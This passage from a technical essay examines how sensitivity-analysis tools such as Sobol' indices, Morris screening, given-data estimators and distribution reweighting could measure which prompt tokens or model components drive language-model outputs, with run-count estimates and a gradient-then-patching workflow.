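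It can be hard to tell whether dependence between inputs has distorted a result. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which presents a composite score for efficient use of AI tokens, reports a first-order index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48 for one input. When inputs are independent, the true first-order index cannot exceed the total index. The paper attributes the discrepancy to a correlation of −0.30 with another input. But its estimator draws each input separately, so the sampled inputs were independent even if the real data are correlated. Estimation error seems a likelier cause.

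A language model also writes a sequence, whereas a climate study can analyze a single number. Guo and colleagues suggest scoring longer answers by taking the logit of each token in the correct answer, subtracting the logit of a wrong alternative, and adding up the differences. They offer this as theory and have tested only single tokens. The researcher also has to specify both the correct and the wrong answer in advance.

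Language models usually pick their words at random as well, which can hide an influential input. Hart, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2016), in *Efficient Computation of Sobol' Indices for Stochastic Models*, use the example

$$Y = \mu + \sigma W,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are uncertain inputs and $W$ is random noise that averages zero. Averaging over the noise first leaves only $\mu$, so $\sigma$ gets an index of 0. Computing the indices for each value of the noise and then averaging them gives $\sigma$ an index of 0.34 if $\mu$ ranges from 0 to 1 and $\sigma$ from 1 to 2. In the same way, a phrase that makes a model's answers more erratic without changing the average score would look irrelevant to anyone who averaged the score over many answers. Rauba and colleagues avoid this by comparing whole sets of answers.

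Finally, a variance share describes a population of inputs, but a user often wants to know about one answer. Masking the words of a single prompt is a compromise, and the computation it needs is the easiest to work out.

### The arithmetic for 1,000 tokens

The resampling method takes $N(k+2)$ runs for $k$ inputs. For a 1,000-token prompt and $N = 1{,}000$, this would be 1,002,000 runs, or about 28 hours at a tenth of a second per run. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass.

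Analyzing model components is no easier. It would take 1,026,000 runs per pair of prompts for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.7 trillion for the 2.7 billion neurons that Kramár and colleagues counted in Chinchilla.

A smaller $N$ may be enough to rank inputs. In tests by Puy and colleagues, 2 to 20 runs per input were enough. That would be 2,000 to 20,000 runs here, but those tests had at most 100 inputs. There are three other ways to reduce the number of runs.

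**Grouping.** If the prompt has 40 sentences and each mask hides or shows a whole sentence, the resampling method takes 42,000 runs. A group's total index covers every effect that involves any of its members, so if it is zero, the researcher can ignore the whole group. Grouping can also simplify the analysis. In the earlier model $Y = X_1 + 5X_2X_3$, treating the second and third inputs as one raises their first-order index from 0 to 0.893, because the group's index includes their interaction. However, the index doesn't show which member matters.

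Image networks show the difference that grouping inputs makes. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) used 65,536 sample points to compute Sobol' indices for a network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. The ranking was useful because a network retrained on the four leading measurements was right about 80% of the time, compared with 82.5% for all eight and 69% for the other four. They call the method practically impossible for larger image networks, including VGG-16, but Fel and colleagues had already applied it to that architecture by grouping the pixels into regions.

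Another option is to describe a text by a few numbers. *A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density* (2026) applied Morris screening and Sobol' indices to such features for two models that find names in user-generated text. The two methods gave consistent results, and information density was the most influential feature. These features have ranges, as a climate parameter does, but the result doesn't show how much individual words matter.

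**Screening.** If a gradient pass reduces 1,000 tokens to 50 candidates, the resampling method needs 52,000 runs to analyze them. The other 950 tokens stay visible throughout, so the method doesn't measure their interactions with the 50. If the gradient pass misses a token because of saturation, the resampling method never tests it.

SPEX and ProxySPEX assume sparsity, meaning that only a small number of interactions matter. By its formula, ProxySPEX would need about 20,000 to 80,000 runs for 1,000 tokens.

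| Method | Runs for 1,000 tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | Effects of tiny changes |
| Removing each token once | 1,001 | Separate effects near the full prompt |
| Morris screening, 10 starting points | 10,010 | Rough list of tokens to drop |
| ProxySPEX | 20,000–80,000 | Total indices and main interactions |
| Resampling 40 sentences | 42,000 | Indices for sentences |
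| SPEX | 43,008 | Main interactions |
| Resampling 50 screened tokens | 52,000 | Indices for those tokens |
| Resampling all tokens | 1,002,000 | Indices for every token |

### Reusing runs that already exist

The number of runs need not depend on the number of inputs at all. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, compute first-order indices from ordinary random runs, provided someone has recorded the input values. For each input, the method has four steps:

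1. Divide the input's range into bins, and sort the runs into the bins by the value of that input.
2. Compute the variance of the output within each bin.
3. Average these variances, weighting each bin by its share of the runs. This estimates how much variance remains once the input is known.
4. Divide by the total variance and subtract the result from 1.

In symbols, if bin $k$ holds a share $P_k$ of the runs and its outputs have variance $s_k^2$, the estimate is

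$$\hat{S}_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_k P_k s_k^2}{s^2}.$$

The same runs serve every input, because only the sorting changes.

The method is biased because the input still varies a little within each bin, and the formula counts that variation as an effect of the other inputs. If the output equals one uniformly distributed input, that input's true index is 1, but two bins of equal width give 0.75 and ten give 0.99. Using more bins reduces the bias but leaves fewer runs in each, which makes the estimate noisier.

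Earlier versions of the method put equal numbers of runs in each bin, which Portone and colleagues show can make the bias much worse. For example, if $Y = X^2$ and $X$ is normally distributed, the true index is 1 because $Y$ depends only on $X$. With 50 equally filled bins, the estimate is about 0.93 however many runs there are, because each outermost bin covers a long tail in which $X^2$ changes quickly. With 50 bins of equal width between −4 and 4, the estimate is about 0.996, because the bins in the tails get very little weight. In a similar test by Portone and colleagues, the bias from equally filled bins was still significant with 100,000 runs. No single way of choosing bins is best for every model, and Portone and colleagues suggest plotting the output against individual inputs to see where it changes fastest.

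Memory is a separate problem, because storing 750,000 runs for a network with 174,128 weights would take about a terabyte. The streaming version uses a first batch of runs to set the bin edges. After that, it stores only the count, the mean, and the sum of squared deviations from the mean for each bin of each weight. It updates these numbers with each new batch and then discards the batch. With 50 bins per weight, they take about 0.2 gigabytes. In a test on a smaller network, processing the runs in batches of 5,000 or more was as fast as processing them all at once.

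When a model has thousands of inputs, the noise in their estimated sensitivity indices adds up. Portone and colleagues tested a function with 1,000 inputs whose first-order indices sum to 0.35. With 1,000 runs, the positive estimates summed to 4.37. The researchers gauge the noise from the negative estimates, which must be errors, and discard every index below four standard deviations of that noise. This cautious rule also removes real effects. With 10,000 runs, the remaining indices summed to only 0.15, less than half the true total. With 100,000 runs, they summed to 0.29.

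The two neural-network tests concern chips that store each weight as an electrical conductance. Programming a conductance precisely takes energy, so engineers want to know which weights most need precision. The inputs in these tests are therefore the programming errors in the weights, not the pixels of an image. One network finds bright spots in simulated satellite images, and the output is the average brightness it predicts. The other classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the output is its accuracy, which programming errors lowered from 88.9% to about 68% on average.

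| | Satellite network | Photograph network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10,696 | 174,128 |
| Runs | 50,000 | 750,000 |
| Weights kept after the noise test | 209 | 1,205 |
| Sum of their first-order indices | 0.96 | 0.28 |

With $N = 1{,}000$, the resampling method would have taken 10.7 million and 174 million runs. It couldn't have been used anyway, because users can't set individual errors in the simulator.

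Both results give engineers a much shorter list of weights to work on. In the satellite network, ten weights account for about half of the variance, and eight of them are in the first layer. But the sums of the indices are rough, because a slightly looser noise test raises the satellite network's sum to 1.14, and exact first-order indices of independent inputs can't add up to more than 1. In the photograph network, most of the variance lies outside the list, probably in interactions that first-order indices can't detect. Portone and colleagues have not yet checked whether programming the listed weights more precisely reduces the variance as predicted.

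For language models, the obvious use is a stored set of randomly masked prompts. A masked word has only two states, visible or hidden, so two bins describe it exactly and the binning bias disappears. With 20,000 masks, the estimate for a word that accounts for 1% of the variance would have a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. Logs of ordinary prompts would be a poor substitute, because the estimate for each word would also include effects of the words that usually accompany it.

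### What if the assumed distribution is wrong?

No distribution over prompts is clearly right, so it would help to know how much an index depends on that choice. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, estimate this without any new runs. They compute the indices once, then reweight each existing run according to how likely it would be under a different distribution. To find the worst case, they differentiate an index with respect to each input's distribution and shift the weights in the direction that changes the index fastest. They stop when the reweighted estimates become too noisy, typically when the standard deviation has grown by half.

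They tested this on a model of a contaminant spreading in a moving fluid, with nine inputs, each uniformly distributed within 30% of its usual value. The source strength had the largest total index, but it fell to fifth place under the least favorable distribution. Three other inputs had little influence under every distribution they tried. In this model, dropping those three would be much safer than relying on the order of the rest.

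The masking rate of a prompt is a similar choice. In the "not good" example, hiding 5% of the words instead of half lowered the total index of "good" from 0.347 to 0.114. With only two words, reweighting the results from one masking rate is enough to get the index for the other. Reweighting quickly becomes unreliable as prompts get longer, because masks that hide half of the words seldom resemble masks that hide 5%. With 10 words, 10,000 reweighted masks that hide half provide less information than 30 masks that hide 5%, and with 100 words they provide practically none.

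Reweighting is still feasible for small changes in the masking rate. For a prompt of 100 words, 10,000 masks that hide half of the words can be reweighted to a 45% masking rate, and they are then about as informative as 3,700 masks drawn at that rate. Reweighting can therefore show whether a ranking is sensitive to small changes in the masking rate, but not whether it would hold for nearly complete prompts. Hart and Gremaud's method also changes each input's distribution separately, so it can't represent words that tend to occur together.

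### Which tools transfer?

| Tool | Question it answers | What it needs | Nearest language-model counterpart | Evidence so far | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time analysis | What does one change do here? | $k+1$ runs | Activation patching; removing one word | Beat gradients on two text classifiers; misses backup heads in GPT-2 small | Misses interactions |
| Morris screening | Which inputs can we drop? | $R(k+1)$ runs and a natural step size | Replacing words from many starting prompts | Agrees with Sobol' indices on a few text features | No natural step between words |
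| Derivative-based global measures | Which inputs can't matter much? | Gradients at many points; continuous inputs | Squared gradients averaged over mixed activations | Inconsistent on handwritten digits | Misses sharp edges; words are discrete |
| First-order and total indices | What share of the variance does an input cause, alone or with others? | $N(k+2)$ runs; independent inputs | Random masks; swapped activations | Masked texts of about 1,000 words; layer groups in two models | Number of runs; unnatural prompts |
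| Shapley effects | How should dependent inputs share the variance? | Many groups of inputs | Shapley values of attention heads | Those values divide performance, not variance | Number of groups; credit for unused inputs |
| Emulators | What would the model do at settings nobody ran? | A simple pattern in the outputs | Boosted trees in ProxySPEX | Predict masked outputs better than one score per word | A new emulator for every prompt |
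| Reuse of existing samples | What first-order shares do past runs imply? | Random runs with recorded inputs | Stored sets of masked prompts | Two image networks | Misses interactions |

One-at-a-time analysis can already be used on large language models, though it has the same weaknesses there as elsewhere. Emulators can be used now too, at least for masked prompts, and they supply several of the other measures without further model runs. For example, the Fourier coefficients from ProxySPEX give Shapley effects as well as total indices, because the masks hide words independently. In the "not good" example, the Shapley effect of "not" is 0.82, which is its own 0.653 plus half of the 0.333 for the interaction, and the Shapley effect of "good" is 0.18.

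However, these indices describe the emulator, and Hart and colleagues consider it largely an open question how well an emulator's indices match those of the original model. Testing the emulator on new masks only partly addresses this. If it predicts 60% of the variance, the other 40% could come from any of the words.

Butler and colleagues also tried their emulator on the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. Accounting for interactions let them remove more heads than a method that gives each head a single score.

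Reusing stored runs should work almost unchanged for masked prompts, although the published tests are on image networks. It would suit a researcher who already has the runs and wants a first ranking.

The resampling method works for large language models only when inputs are grouped, such as into sentences or layers, because otherwise it takes too many runs. Calculating Shapley effects from every combination of inputs has the same limitation, since even ten sections of a prompt take 1,024 runs. Morris screening suits numerical features of a text better than words.

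Derivative-based measures don't yet transfer to words, because there is no continuous range between one word and another. They are more promising for components such as attention heads. A researcher could move each head's activation a random fraction of the way from its value on one prompt to its value on another, choosing each head's fraction separately, and average the squared gradients over many such mixtures. The theorem by Sobol' and Kucherenko would then give an upper bound on each head's total index over these mixtures. Covering all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B with 100 mixtures would take 100 forward and 100 backward passes. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the estimate could miss the sharp edges between stable regions.

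Shapley effects for dependent activations and variance shares over natural prompts are furthest from practical use. Both require a believable distribution over inputs that depend on each other, which more computing power alone won't provide.

### Combining gradients with interventions

Scholbeck and colleagues describe a common workflow in sensitivity analysis, which is to screen the inputs with Morris's method or derivatives and then run the more compute-intensive analysis on those that remain. Zhang and Wang's "Screen–Flag–Fix" procedure is the closest published equivalent for language models. It estimates every component's effect with attribution patching, flags doubtful estimates with the reliability score, and corrects the flagged ones for curvature.

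They prove a limit on the error this leaves. If every estimate with a score below $\tau$ goes uncorrected, the error in the sum of all the effects is at most $\tau$ times the total size of those estimates, plus a remainder. For example, if $\tau$ is 0.1 and the uncorrected estimates add up to 2 in size, the limit is 0.2 plus the remainder. But the remainder depends on how fast the curvature changes along each patch, which is hard to know in practice. On factual completion, even the five-step correction left errors of about 50%, so real interventions are a safer last step. A procedure for components could look like this:

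1. Choose the score, the pairs of prompts, and what will replace each activation.
2. Estimate the effect of every component with a gradient method.
3. Compute the curvature term for each component, and rank components by the size of the estimate plus the size of the curvature term.
4. Patch the top of the list for real, along with a random sample of the rest.
5. Disable the main components and repeat the gradient screen to find backups.
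6. Test the most important components together, in every combination if there are about ten.

The third step uses the curvature term to rank heads by size, whereas Zhang and Wang use it to flag heads with a threshold. If their threshold flagged 40% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, as it did in one test on a smaller model, a researcher would have to run about 410 patches, many of them on heads with tiny effects. Ranking by size concentrates the patches on heads where an error could change the conclusion. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching ranked head 11 in layer 4 too low, at 27th. The curvature term moved it up to 12th, so a researcher who patched the top 20 would have found it.

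Some evidence suggests that errors are concentrated enough for selective checking to work. In one GPT-2 example, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. They also show that choosing which components to measure requires different information from correcting the estimates for the rest. If an estimate is 0.3 too high on half of the prompts and 0.3 too low on the others, the component is worth measuring, but no fixed correction will help because the average error is zero. A few measurements are enough to correct an estimate on every prompt if it is always 0.3 too high.

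The random sample in the fourth step is a limited safeguard. If 50 randomly chosen heads all have small effects, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the unmeasured heads have large ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, that could still be more than 50 heads.

For attention heads on a single pair of prompts, the gradient screen saves little compute, since patching every head takes only 1,024 runs. It becomes worthwhile with many prompts, or with neurons, which are far too numerous to patch one by one. Most steps of the procedure have some evidence behind them, but nobody seems to have compared the whole procedure with simpler methods that use the same compute.

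Researchers may not need gradients to study prompts. Removing the sentences of a 40-sentence prompt one at a time takes 41 runs, including one of the original prompt. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, but random masks, which remove several sentences at once, can reveal the overlap. ProxySPEX, which uses such masks, would take about 430 to 1,700 runs for 40 sentences, by its formula. Researchers can then look at single words in the few sentences that matter. Finally, they can delete or rewrite those sentences in an otherwise normal prompt, as Kang and colleagues did with the trolley problem.
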